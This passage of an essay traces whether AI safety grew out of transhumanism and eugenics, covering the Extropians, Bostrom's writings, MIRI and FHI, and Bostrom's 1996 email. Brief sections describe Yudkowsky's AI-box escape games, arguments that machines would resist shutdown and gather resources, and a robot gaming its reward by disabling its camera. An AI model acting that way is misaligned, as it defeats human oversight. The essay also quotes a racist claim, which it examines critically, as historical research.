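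But "created" is too strong. Even if Huxley, Haldane and Muller had written nothing, transhumanists could have taken the hope of unlimited life from Condorcet, revival after death from Ettinger, and the settlement of space from Fyodorov. Bernal would be harder to replace, but he turned to the idea of a machine body because he decided eugenics could not achieve what he wanted. The eugenicists' main contribution was a programme for controlling human heredity and the belief that some people's heredity is worth more than others'. Later transhumanists may not have got even this from Huxley, since Quinn (1998), in *The first transhumanist*, had to ask the Extropians' list whether anyone knew Huxley's writing.

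## What 1990s transhumanists took from eugenics

Julian Huxley stepped down as president of the Eugenics Society in 1962, and the modern transhumanist movement began in California in 1988. The second link holds only if the new movement got eugenic ideas from Huxley's generation, either by reading its work or through others.

### The Extropians

Max More came to transhumanism through cryonics. Born Max O'Connor, he helped to pioneer cryonics in England in the mid-1980s, around the time he was studying at Oxford (Hughes 2002, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*). In 1988 he moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and, with a fellow student who wrote as T. O. Morrow, founded the magazine *Extropy*, a title Morrow had coined as an opposite to "entropy". They started an email list in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, and held their first conference in 1994. Most Extropians never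 met one another and took part only through the list. Yudkowsky got his start there, and Bostrom sent his 1996 email to it.

In a 1990 essay, More defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that "seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". His examples of the technologies that would change us were brain science, life extension, nanotechnology, machine intelligence and living in space. He did not mention genetics. His *The Extropian Principles* (1998) included genetic engineering among fifteen technologies that he expected to speed up the change.

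More's politics were opposed to first-wave eugenics. Early versions of his principles included "spontaneous order", the belief that free people trading and experimenting do better than any planner. He got this largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. In 1998 he replaced it with a milder principle, "open society", but he still rejected central control by "self-proclaimed experts" and any coercion for the supposed good of the whole. He also told Extropians to concentrate on improving themselves rather than other people. Huxley had wanted humanity to plan its own heredity, so More was rejecting much of what Huxley stood for, whether or not he had read him. In a poll of the email list in early 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

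A libertarian can still believe that some people are superior to others, and the Extropians had sources for that belief too. The Observer (1995) listed Nietzsche among their influences, along with Rand, Hayek, comic books and cryonics. Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed* notes that More once equated the "optimal Extropian" with Nietzsche's *Übermensch*. Hughes found it understandable that critics associated such a movement with European fascism, though More repeatedly rejected the comparison. But Extropians who looked down on ordinary people could have learned to do so from Rand's novels rather than from Galton.

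Max More ended the 1998 principles with a reading list of more than seventy books. The list omits Galton, Huxley, Haldane, Bernal and Muller. Its closest link to eugenics may be a novel, Robert Heinlein's *Methuselah's Children*, in which a foundation pays people with long-lived grandparents to marry one another. Galton's proposed dowries for gifted young women would have worked in much the same way. The novel is a real trace of eugenics, but a small one in so long a list.

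The futurist FM-2030, by contrast, has three books on the list. He was born F. M. Esfandiary, taught in New York in the 1960s and later became More's friend and supporter. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989), he scored readers on things like how much they travelled, how they had altered their bodies and how far they had rejected the traditional family. Bostrom later complained that nobody had explained why a person with a nose job and a lot of air miles was closer to being posthuman. The test was silly, but it measured how people lived rather than what they had inherited. FM-2030 also wanted humanity to move beyond nations, ethnic groups and races.

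Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) is also on the list, argued that molecule-sized machines would one day rearrange matter atom by atom, which might let doctors cure most diseases, reverse ageing and revive the frozen dead. Extropians who expected this within a few decades had little reason to worry about who was having children. Hughes observed that most transhumanists took no interest in other people's reproductive decisions, because they assumed that gene therapy, drugs or nanotechnology would deal with inherited limitations.

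### When the movement found Huxley

In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More maintains that the modern movement coined the word "transhumanism" independently and learned of Huxley's earlier use only years later. He has an interest in this account because it makes him the founder. But his reading list supports it, as does the fact that a member had to ask the Extropians in 1998 whether anyone knew Huxley's writing.

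The Extropians were already looking for intellectual predecessors by then. In a 1997 message to the list titled *History of transhumanism*, More recommended a talk that Reilly Jones had given two years earlier on the roots of extropic thinking since ancient times. More credits Jones with drawing attention to Pico della Mirandola, the Renaissance philosopher who imagined God telling Adam to choose his own nature. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, from about 2003, does discuss Huxley, though it misnames him "Julius" at one point. It lists him among thinkers whose ideas "were known", without saying when or to whom. The institute criticised him for expecting man to remain man, whereas More wanted people to become something else.

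The word may still have come from Huxley indirectly. FM-2030 and Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, were both writing about "transhumans" by 1972, and Ettinger later could not remember where he had first come across the term. Even if it did come from Huxley, people could have adopted the word without adopting his beliefs.

More allows that Haldane and Bernal may have had an indirect influence. One likely route for Bernal's ideas was the physicist Freeman Dyson, who gave a lecture in Bernal's honour in 1972 and named it after Bernal's book. More introduced his principles with a quotation from Dyson, and extropians who read Dyson on settling space probably picked up some of Bernal's ideas too. However, Bernal was the one early figure who thought eugenics could never achieve enough.

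Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traced the movement's ancestry back to the *Epic of Gilgamesh*. He wrote that Haldane's *Daedalus* set off a chain of discussions about the future, including Bernal's book, and that Ettinger continued the tradition Haldane and Bernal had started. He also wrote that Huxley was apparently the first to use the word "transhumanism". This is the critics' best evidence of descent, because a leading transhumanist names eugenicists as forebears. But placing Ettinger in a tradition does not show that he had read its founders. When Bostrom describes how the movement itself formed, he writes about cryonics, FM-2030, Drexler and the Extropians' email list.

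Bostrom was also selective in describing these forebears. He introduces Huxley as a distinguished biologist, the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, but does not mention the Eugenics Society. A few paragraphs earlier he deplores forced sterilisation in the United States, and notes that left-leaning progressives as well as racists had feared for the gene pool. He does not say that Huxley and Haldane were among those progressives. Critics can fairly complain that he left out the unflattering history. The omission doesn't show that he took his own views from these men, since people who pick their intellectual forebears in retrospect tend to pick ones who make them look good.

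### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted transhumanism to be academically respectable and open to people of any politics. Many Europeans in the movement had tired of the Extropians' libertarianism. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than a hundred countries.

Pearce is a utilitarian who wants to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering. Of all the founders' ideas, this one most resembles a programme for changing a population's heredity, since it could mean rewriting the genes of whole species. But Pearce argues for it on the grounds that pain is bad, and it does not require some families to have more children than others.

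Hughes, who later co-wrote the attack on the acronym TESCREAL, became the association's secretary after a meeting in 2001. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued for "democratic transhumanism", in which governments would make enhancement safe and available to everyone while individuals controlled their own bodies. His politics were much closer to Huxley's than More's were. They did not put him further from eugenics than More, because a government that pays for genetic services has more influence over who is born than one that stays out. Hughes even included the Oneida Community, a nineteenth-century American commune that arranged its members' breeding, among the forerunners of a technological left. But he wanted equal access to enhancement, whereas Huxley wanted equality partly so that eugenicists could see whom to select.

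### What transhumanists said about eugenics

The association answered the charge of eugenics in its Transhumanist FAQ, which Bostrom produced with help from many others. In the 2003 version, it condemned forced sterilisation, the race and class prejudice behind it, and the belief that selective breeding could achieve much in a useful length of time. It held that parents must be free to decide whether and how to have children and what technology to use, and that the law should step in only in extreme cases, such as a genetic change that would clearly harm the child. Version 3.0, on the website What is Transhumanism?, still includes the question "Do transhumanists advocate eugenics?"

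But the association went beyond parental freedom, adding that parents arguably have a moral responsibility to use safe and effective methods to have healthy children, just as they have a duty to get medical care for a sick child. It also accepted that governments could pay for services such as genetic counselling, leading to fewer disabilities in the next generation, and acknowledged that some disability activists would call this eugenic. The activists have a point by Wilson's definition, because fewer disabilities in the next generation is an aim for a population. The idea of a parental duty more likely came from Savulescu than from Huxley, since Savulescu had argued for a similar duty in 2001 and Bostrom discusses him in the 2005 history.

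The Extropy Institute gave a narrower answer, rejecting "racialist eugenics" as contrary to human liberty and unsupported by science. This left open what it thought of eugenics without the racism. In *Advocates for transhuman*, the Center for Genetics and Society (CGS), a critic of the movement, noted that some transhumanists avoid the word "eugenics" by defining it as authoritarian, while others try to rescue it from its association with the Nazis. CGS accepted that most transhumanists reject openly racist eugenics, but thought they shared the old eugenicists' "obsession" with using genetic and reproductive technology to create superior humans. That description fits some transhumanists, but it fits the Extropians poorly because they were far more excited about nanotechnology and cryonics.

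In 2000 Hughes revealed that one website in a ring of linked transhumanist sites was full of neo-Nazi propaganda. Its owner, who called himself Marcus Eugenicus, wanted to create a superior species through genetic engineering, selective breeding and state coercion, and believed the world was "caught in a dysgenic trend". Members of the ring argued about whether a neo-Nazi could be a transhumanist and whether to expel him. Most abhorred his Nazism, though some clearly enjoyed his attacks on political correctness. The man who ran the ring refused to expel him and closed the ring instead. In February 2002 the World Transhumanist Association resolved that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism and declared Eugenicus and his group unacceptable.

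The movement's main organisation formally rejected a member of the ring who preached first-wave eugenics, which is evidence that such eugenics was not already part of the movement's creed. The episode also shows that transhumanism could attract such people. Hughes conceded that its core ideas "can be mated with any secular ideology".

### "Dysgenic" pressures

The best evidence that a eugenic idea survived in the movement is four short paragraphs in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper lists 23 existential risks. Bostrom calls five of them "crunches", in which human life continues but never becomes posthuman. The third crunch is "dysgenic" pressures (Bostrom's quotation marks).

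Bostrom writes that an advanced civilisation may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people, and that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated in some places. If such selection continued for long enough, he suggests, we might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species, which he names *homo philoprogenitus*, or "lover of many offspring".

Bostrom spends the rest of the passage giving reasons not to worry. IQ scores have risen dramatically over the past century (the Flynn effect), although he adds that nobody has settled whether people have really become better at thinking. He also predicts that genetic engineering will soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence, health and long life. Human evolution is so slow, he writes, that other developments will make the issue "moot" before it has any significant effect. He ends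 his discussion of crunches by judging them much less likely than sudden extinction and advising readers not to let them dominate their thinking.

Torres and other critics treat the listing as a sign of eugenic thinking, and to some extent it is. The opening paragraph repeats Galton's worry that the ablest people have too few children. That worry makes sense only if differences in intellectual achievement are partly genetic, which Bostrom assumes without saying so. He gives no source for the claim about fertility, though he gives two for the Flynn effect.

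Bostrom's Latin name also has a eugenic precedent. Charles Galton Darwin, Huxley's predecessor as president of the Eugenics Society, suggested in 1960 that contraception might eventually lead to a world populated by "Homo progenitivus", people with a stronger instinct to have children. The ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted him in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), a very widely read essay, so Bostrom may have come across the idea there. But he mentions neither man in the passage, and he could easily have thought of the joke himself.

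A quotation that stops at *homo philoprogenitus* is still misleading, because it makes Bostrom seem to warn of a danger that he dismisses. The point about timescale matters most. Huxley thought people had to take over the selecting because natural selection was so slow, whereas Bostrom concluded that natural selection was too slow to matter. Bostrom also does not propose a programme here, which eugenics would require.

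The omitted sentences don't entirely clear Bostrom, though. He doesn't question in them whether talent is inherited in the way the worry requires, and he answers a fear from first-wave eugenics with genetic engineering, a second-wave remedy. He also tried to list the risks in each class roughly in order of probability, and he put dysgenic pressures above the possibility that the technology for a posthuman world proves too difficult to build. That is surprisingly high for a problem he considers moot. Critics may fairly say that he thought a dysgenic decline was worth listing among existential risks, as long as they add that he did not expect it to happen.

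### How far the second link holds

The second link is overstated. Transhumanists of the 1990s and early 2000s did hold some eugenic ideas, including Galton's fear about birth rates and a duty to have healthier children. But there is little evidence that they inherited these from Huxley's generation. The Extropians seem to have discovered that generation only after founding their own movement. Transhumanists could have found both ideas in the work of living writers. Savulescu was defending the duty, and Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray had revived the fear in *The Bell Curve* in 1994, eight years before Bostrom's paper.

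## Did AI safety come out of transhumanism?

It is much easier to document how the transhumanists of the 1990s influenced AI safety than how Huxley influenced them. Several of AI safety's founders met on the Extropians' email list, wrote down what they hoped for, and set up institutions that left records. But people who say that AI safety came out of transhumanism may mean that transhumanists founded its first institutions, that they supplied its core arguments, or that they define the field today. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

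### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was twenty when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the first organisation to work on what researchers now call AI alignment. He founded it to speed up the development of AI. In early 2000 he published "The Singularitarian Principles" and opened SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", an email list for discussing superintelligence and transhumanism. In May, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he rushed out a new version of a design called "Coding a Transhuman AI". On 27 July he founded the institute with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians' email list.

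MIRI, as the institute has called itself since 2013, says that its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that such a machine would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to make it share them. The institute then put most of its research into that problem, but until 2006 its official mission was still to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI.

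The institute's early fundraising appeals were as optimistic as anything the Extropians wrote. Gleiberman's critical study *Effective Altruism* (2023) quotes one from 2002, in which the institute told donors that no other cause would do as much good with a small donation, because a superintelligence could solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger directly.

In March of the same year, Yudkowsky played an AI locked inside a computer and tried to persuade a volunteer, through typed conversation alone, to let it out. The volunteer did, and so did another in July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. These games proved little about machines, since a person played the AI, but they show how safety first came up among transhumanists, as a practical problem for people who intended to build a superintelligence.

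MIRI shows all four kinds of evidence for descent: its founders were active transhumanists, they said so in the titles of their papers, the organisation survives under a new name, and it still expects superintelligence. But its conclusion has changed completely. MIRI now says that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem.

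### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom brought the subject into a university. In Ough's account, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom learned from Savulescu, who had proposed procreative beneficence, that the IT entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which went to Bostrom's new institute. According to institute legend, repeated in *The Misfit Prodigy*, Bostrom won Martin over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. One of Bostrom's first hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede and Extropian.

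The institute started with human enhancement. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of improving people's cognition. The staff worked on it with Savulescu's centre for practical ethics, with which they shared offices. In 2008 they also held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that by 2010 they expected enhancement to matter little in the coming years compared with AI and global catastrophes, so most of them moved on from it. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, whose chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

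*Superintelligence* made the institute famous. Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI, and Elon Musk became a donor. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave the institute £14.9 million in two grants in 2017 and 2018, and its staff grew to about forty. The institute then fell out with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which froze its hiring in 2020, and the university closed it in April 2024. By then its former staff had spread through the field. Jan Leike, for example, later helped create the standard method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers, and then led alignment research at OpenAI.

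The institute's funding gives the charge less support than critics might expect. Sandberg calculates that until 2016 about 60% of it came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from a reinsurance company that wanted help with its risk models, and 20% from private donors. Technology billionaires mattered more to the Singularity Institute and to the companies. According to the database LittleSis, Demis Hassabis was the DeepMind co-founder who won Thiel over at the Singularity Summit. Hassabis also spoke at the Oxford institute's first conference on AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* was circulating.

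Transhumanists therefore did found the first institutions of AI safety, but not all the early ones. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees joined Jaan Tallinn in starting the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Rees had published a book in 2003 on humanity's chances of surviving the century, independently of the Extropians.

### What could have passed down this line

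The historians Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier suggest that FM-2030, a futurist whom More befriended, may have passed eugenic ideas on to the Extropians. *Cosmos-politanism* describes his 1973 proposal for a World Child Center, sponsored by the United Nations, where geneticists and demographers would select cells to "decrease the quantity and increase the quality of newborn life". He called it primitive to leave such decisions to individuals. The proposal closely resembled Huxley's eugenics. The Extropians therefore had more eugenics in their background than their principles suggest, although they rejected all central planning.

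In 2003 Bostrom wrote that a libertarian approach was less appropriate to reproduction than to other matters, and he thought governments should subsidise beneficial enhancements and ban harmful ones. On Bell and Taillandier's reading, he and his colleagues also believed that people living now have a special obligation to create descendants with the highest moral capacity, whether biological or machine.

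This preference for better successors is the idea that most plausibly passed from eugenics through transhumanism to the founders of AI safety. It may explain what some of them hoped a well-made superintelligence would lead to. But the argument that a badly made one could kill everyone does not depend on it, and would be just as alarming to someone who wanted human beings to stay as they are.

### From boundless expansion to extinction

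"Boundless expansion" came first in More's early list of Extropian principles. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier traces how transhumanists moved from such hopes to warnings of catastrophe. She distinguishes a libertarian vision of revolutionary change, a liberal one of gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, and a conservative one of preserving intelligence and civilisation by reducing existential risk. Her earlier article, *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), found that transhumanists also disagreed about what would bring about the future. Some relied on individual freedom and some on the market, while others wanted to add up everyone's interests over the very long term.

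The ideas changed as well as the tone. Extropians trusted free people to try things, make mistakes and learn from them. By 1999 Bostrom and other transhumanists were warning of disasters that would destroy humanity the first time they happened, leaving nobody to learn from them. Anyone who accepts that such disasters are possible has a strong reason to give up More's faith in spontaneous order, at least for the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom gave it up and called for international control, and in 2002 he argued that preventing humanity's destruction would justify violating a country's sovereignty.

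Some transhumanists thought Bostrom had moved away from transhumanism. Steve Fuller, a sociologist sympathetic to transhumanism, complained in a 2015 essay for the IEET, the think tank Bostrom had co-founded, that Bostrom's idea of existential risk was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Goertzel (2015) published a long critique of *Superintelligence* and found its arguments close to those Yudkowsky had been making for fifteen years. The fear of AI came from transhumanists, but other transhumanists opposed it from the start, so being a transhumanist does not determine which side a person takes.

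Gleiberman is more suspicious. She argues that transhumanists knew they looked like cranks and set out to make themselves respectable. Hughes advised them in 2002 to stress safety and fairness if they wanted public support. In her account, they then presented the same technologies first as humanitarian aid and later as dangers that only careful development could avert. She calls this inoculation, meaning that a movement admits a weakness early to protect itself from attack. She considers longtermism to be transhumanism under a new name and calls effective altruism its "Trojan horse".

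Gleiberman is right that the goals hardly changed. Bostrom has said that never developing machine intelligence would be a huge tragedy, and he counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. But a rebranding of transhumanism should promote the technologies transhumanists want. Yudkowsky has instead spent years telling people not to build superintelligence, and MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building it, even if its leaders still hope to see it one day. Gleiberman also says she shares the concern about the dangers of emerging technologies, so she evidently doesn't think that only transhumanists can have it.

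### The fear of machines since 1863

The English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in June 1863. He applied Darwin's theory to machinery and concluded that machines would eventually replace people as the dominant form of life, much as people had come to dominate horses and dogs. He proposed destroying every machine immediately. Galton, who had also been reading Darwin, published his first article on hereditary talent two years later, but he was worried about who was having children.

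In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler described in his novel *Erewhon*. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, argued in a 1965 paper that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could then design a better one again, and Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

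Good opened the paper by saying that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine soon. The writer James Barrat has reported that in an unpublished 1998 note, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He had gone from enthusiasm to fear, as Yudkowsky would a few years later.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the alignment problem in 1960. If we use a machine that we cannot interrupt effectively, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want. He compared the problem to stories in which a magical talisman grants exactly what a person wished for. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe quoted him in 2016 and wrote that nobody had solved the problem yet.

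This line of descent is better supported than the one from Galton because the later writers name the earlier ones. Turing cited Butler, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom cite Good. None of these predecessors needed a belief about human heredity to reach his conclusion.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom did add a great deal. They argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so its intelligence would not by itself make it kind. Bostrom's 2003 example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach into them. They also argued that nearly any goal would give a machine reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both would help it pursue that goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published the best-known early version of that argument in 2008. These arguments are what most people now mean by the case for AI risk.

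### Russell and "Concrete Problems"

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, did more than anyone else in the 2010s to make the problem respectable among computer scientists. He had ties to the earlier group. The 2009 edition of the textbook discusses Yudkowsky's work, and in 2013 Russell gave the keynote at a conference that Bostrom's institute hosted. But he put the problem in terms of his own discipline. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it, so he proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want and have to learn it from them.

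"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by six researchers, most of them at Google and OpenAI, used a cleaning robot to illustrate how AI could cause accidents. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. The paper also discussed how people could supervise a robot whose work they had no time to check, how it could explore without doing something disastrous like putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and how it would cope in a building unlike the one where it had learned. It mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence but said that one need not invoke such extreme scenarios to discuss accidents.

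"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the transhumanist background unnecessary to the research, and many researchers have discussed its five problems without mentioning the posthuman future. Still, the paper came partly from the same circle. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had written a paper on logic with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Dario Amodei, another co-author, was recommending Kurzweil to a friend in 2007.

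The claim that transhumanists supplied AI safety's core arguments is therefore overstated. They gave the case for AI risk its best-known modern form and kept working on it when hardly anyone else would. But the central worry, that people may lose control of machines more capable than themselves, was already more than a century old. Computer scientists have since restated much of the rest without relying on hopes for a posthuman future.

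### Peter Singer, Derek Parfit and the long term

Effective altruists, who brought most of the early recruits and money to AI safety, also drew on ideas from outside transhumanism. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer, writing about famine, argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we ought to do it, and that a dying child's distance from us makes no moral difference. Singer later signed the 2021 defence of the word "eugenics", but nothing in his 1972 argument concerns who should be born. Persuaded by this argument, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise a tenth of their income to effective charities. At first most of them gave to fight poverty.

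Gleiberman thinks the work on poverty made it easier to lead people from an uncontroversial cause to a radical one. Some evidence supports this. Ord was already writing with Bostrom in 2006, three years before he co-founded Giving What We Can, and their joint article defended the enhancement of human intelligence, so he certainly knew the transhumanists' ideas early. But this doesn't show that he used poverty as bait, and he probably wouldn't have given away so much of his salary if he were only pretending to care about it.

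The philosophy of longtermism owes at least as much to Derek Parfit as to Bostrom. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), published four years before the first issue of *Extropy*, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for a billion years. In 1973, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had already called it parochial to care less about people because they live later.

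In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom extended this reasoning to space. He argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling galaxies quickly, even though they could support an enormous number of lives and every second of delay means fewer. Galaxies will last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion, arriving ten million years late would lose only 1% of those lives, while extinction would lose them all. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill cite this paper in their case for longtermism.

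*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) objects to letting the worst imaginable outcome set priorities in this way, and calls for attention to how people and institutions actually use AI. It objects to a style of reasoning that transhumanists and moral philosophers developed together, sometimes while living in the same house. Bostrom and Sandberg lodged with Parfit when they were setting up their institute.

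### Who works in the field now

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the people around AI safety in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the same journal as Gebru and Torres's paper. They name effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as the field's founding ideas. The paper opens with an imaginary but typical recruit, a computer science undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. They argue that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold this community together and spread its ideas into industry and government.

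Insiders give much the same account. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits effective altruism and rationalism with popularising AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, perhaps losing some of universities' strengths as a result.

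This is good evidence that effective altruists and rationalists shaped the field and still recruit for it, but weaker evidence about transhumanism, which Ahmed and colleagues do not list among the founding ideas. They also chose to study the community that shares these ideas, so we can't tell from their work how much safety research happens outside it. Silva's count of conference papers suggests there may be a good deal, because a field that has grown so fast must consist largely of newcomers. Nobody seems to have done a large survey of these newcomers' views on transhumanism.

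AI safety experts also disagree more than members of a movement with a single creed should. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed seventeen of them and found that many considered a takeover by misaligned AI the main threat, but that more people opposed the standard views than expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to give percentages for the whole field, but they do show that its specialists dispute the basics.

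The answer also depends on what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simple view that it includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, Gebru works in AI safety, and transhumanists do not define the field. But the paper also notes that many researchers and organisations talk as if safety meant preventing catastrophes from future systems. On this narrower view, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's influence is much easier to see.

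### Concern outside the lineage

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, began warning publicly in 2023 that AI might escape human control. Neither came from transhumanism or effective altruism, but both had already encountered the idea through others. In a 2015 profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, Raffi Khatchadourian reported that Hinton told Bostrom at a meeting in London that he thought the situation was hopeless, mainly because he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton then thought that human-level AI was many decades away. Bengio has said that he knew the arguments before ChatGPT came out but did not take them to heart.

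The technology changed their minds. Hinton came to believe from his own research that digital networks might learn better than brains do, partly because thousands of copies of one network can each learn something different and share it almost instantly. His further argument, that gaining more control would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, closely resembles Omohundro's and Bostrom's. So Hinton reached his concerns partly independently. He owes some of the reasoning to the earlier group, but his judgement that the danger is near rests on expertise that Bostrom and Yudkowsky never had.

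Other computer scientists had voiced similar fears before 2023. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list from the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, includes David McAllester, who thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves and called the prospect "incredibly dangerous". In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, at 5%. Grace used to work at Bostrom's institute and her team wrote the questions, so the survey is not wholly independent of the lineage either, although most of the respondents were.

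Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Concern about these risks probably reached many of their officials through writers like Bostrom. But the Chinese government shows no sign of wanting to bring about Bostrom's posthuman future, and it has its own reasons to dislike anything that escapes control.

The claim that transhumanists define AI safety today is therefore wrong for the field as a whole. It is still partly true of a smaller circle, including MIRI, some of the big donors and the heads of several companies, whose hopes for the future resemble those on the Extropians' list. That circle has far more influence than its size suggests. A critic can learn something about what Amodei or Altman is aiming at from what transhumanists wrote in the 1990s, but very little about why Hinton is worried.

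## The 1996 Bostrom email

In the summer of 1996, Nick Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics who occasionally wrote to the Extropians' email list. One of his messages has become the best-known evidence offered for the fourth link, the claim that eugenic attitudes persist in and around AI safety. His beliefs when he wrote it are fairly clear, but people still disagree about how much of it he has taken back and whether it shows anything about anyone else.

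### What Bostrom wrote

The thread was about giving offence. In *Offending People's Minds*, David Musick (1996) told the list that it was sometimes good to present ideas bluntly, "with no sugar coating", because this could provoke people into thinking. He added that he did not mean insulting people.

Bostrom (1996) replied that the more repugnant a statement was, the more it appealed to him, as long as it was logically correct. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", of which he wrote, "I like that sentence and think it is true." He wrote that, based on what he had read, he thought black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and that IQ was highly correlated with what people mean by "smart" and "stupid". He said he might be wrong about the facts, and he denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. But he expected most people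 to hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he wrote out using a racial slur. He concluded that he and many others on the list would appreciate this way of talking, but that it might not work on outsiders.

Bostrom did not mention genes, heredity or who should have children. Torres wrote in Truthdig that the email expressed "exactly the view" that Black people are less intelligent than white people for genetic reasons. *The Bell Curve* had come out two years before the email, so readers might well have guessed that Bostrom had genes in mind, but he gave no cause for the difference he claimed.

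At least three members objected. Sarah Marr (1996) told Bostrom that "stupid" was too emotive for anyone to take objectively, and said that a provocative post by Musick might damage Extropianism as a whole. Fred Moulton (1996) came closest to disputing the claim itself. He called it confusing at best to offer the sentence as an example of a truth, and suggested that people who want to demonstrate offensive truths should choose ones about themselves. Eric Watt Forste (1996) had no objection to discussing such statistics without the "emotional baggage", but doubted that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

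Bostrom kept defending his choice of words for a week. He suggested that "stupid" might lose its sting if people used it as though it were neutral. Marr answered that gay people had reclaimed "queer" by using it for themselves, and that "stupid" would not lose its sting if other people applied it. On 26 August Bostrom wrote that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". On 30 August he was still saying, in a message that Forste quoted, that his sentence did not mean *all* black people.

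The replies suggest that a member could say such a thing on the list without becoming an outcast, and that other members would argue with him, though more about tact than about race. There are too few replies to show what most subscribers thought. The list was still divided in August 2001, when one member compared some of the others in a thread to an acquaintance who had insisted he was not racist but could not help it if black people were stupid. Another member replied that Extropians ought to be able to handle uncomfortable ideas.

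### The apology, claim by claim

Torres found the email in 2022 and asked everyone in the thread whether it was genuine. One of them confirmed that it was. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, who apparently warned Bostrom. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom posted the text on his own website, including the slur. He wrote in *Apology for an Old Email* that he feared somebody would use the worst of his old messages in "smear campaigns", and that he wanted to pre-empt this.

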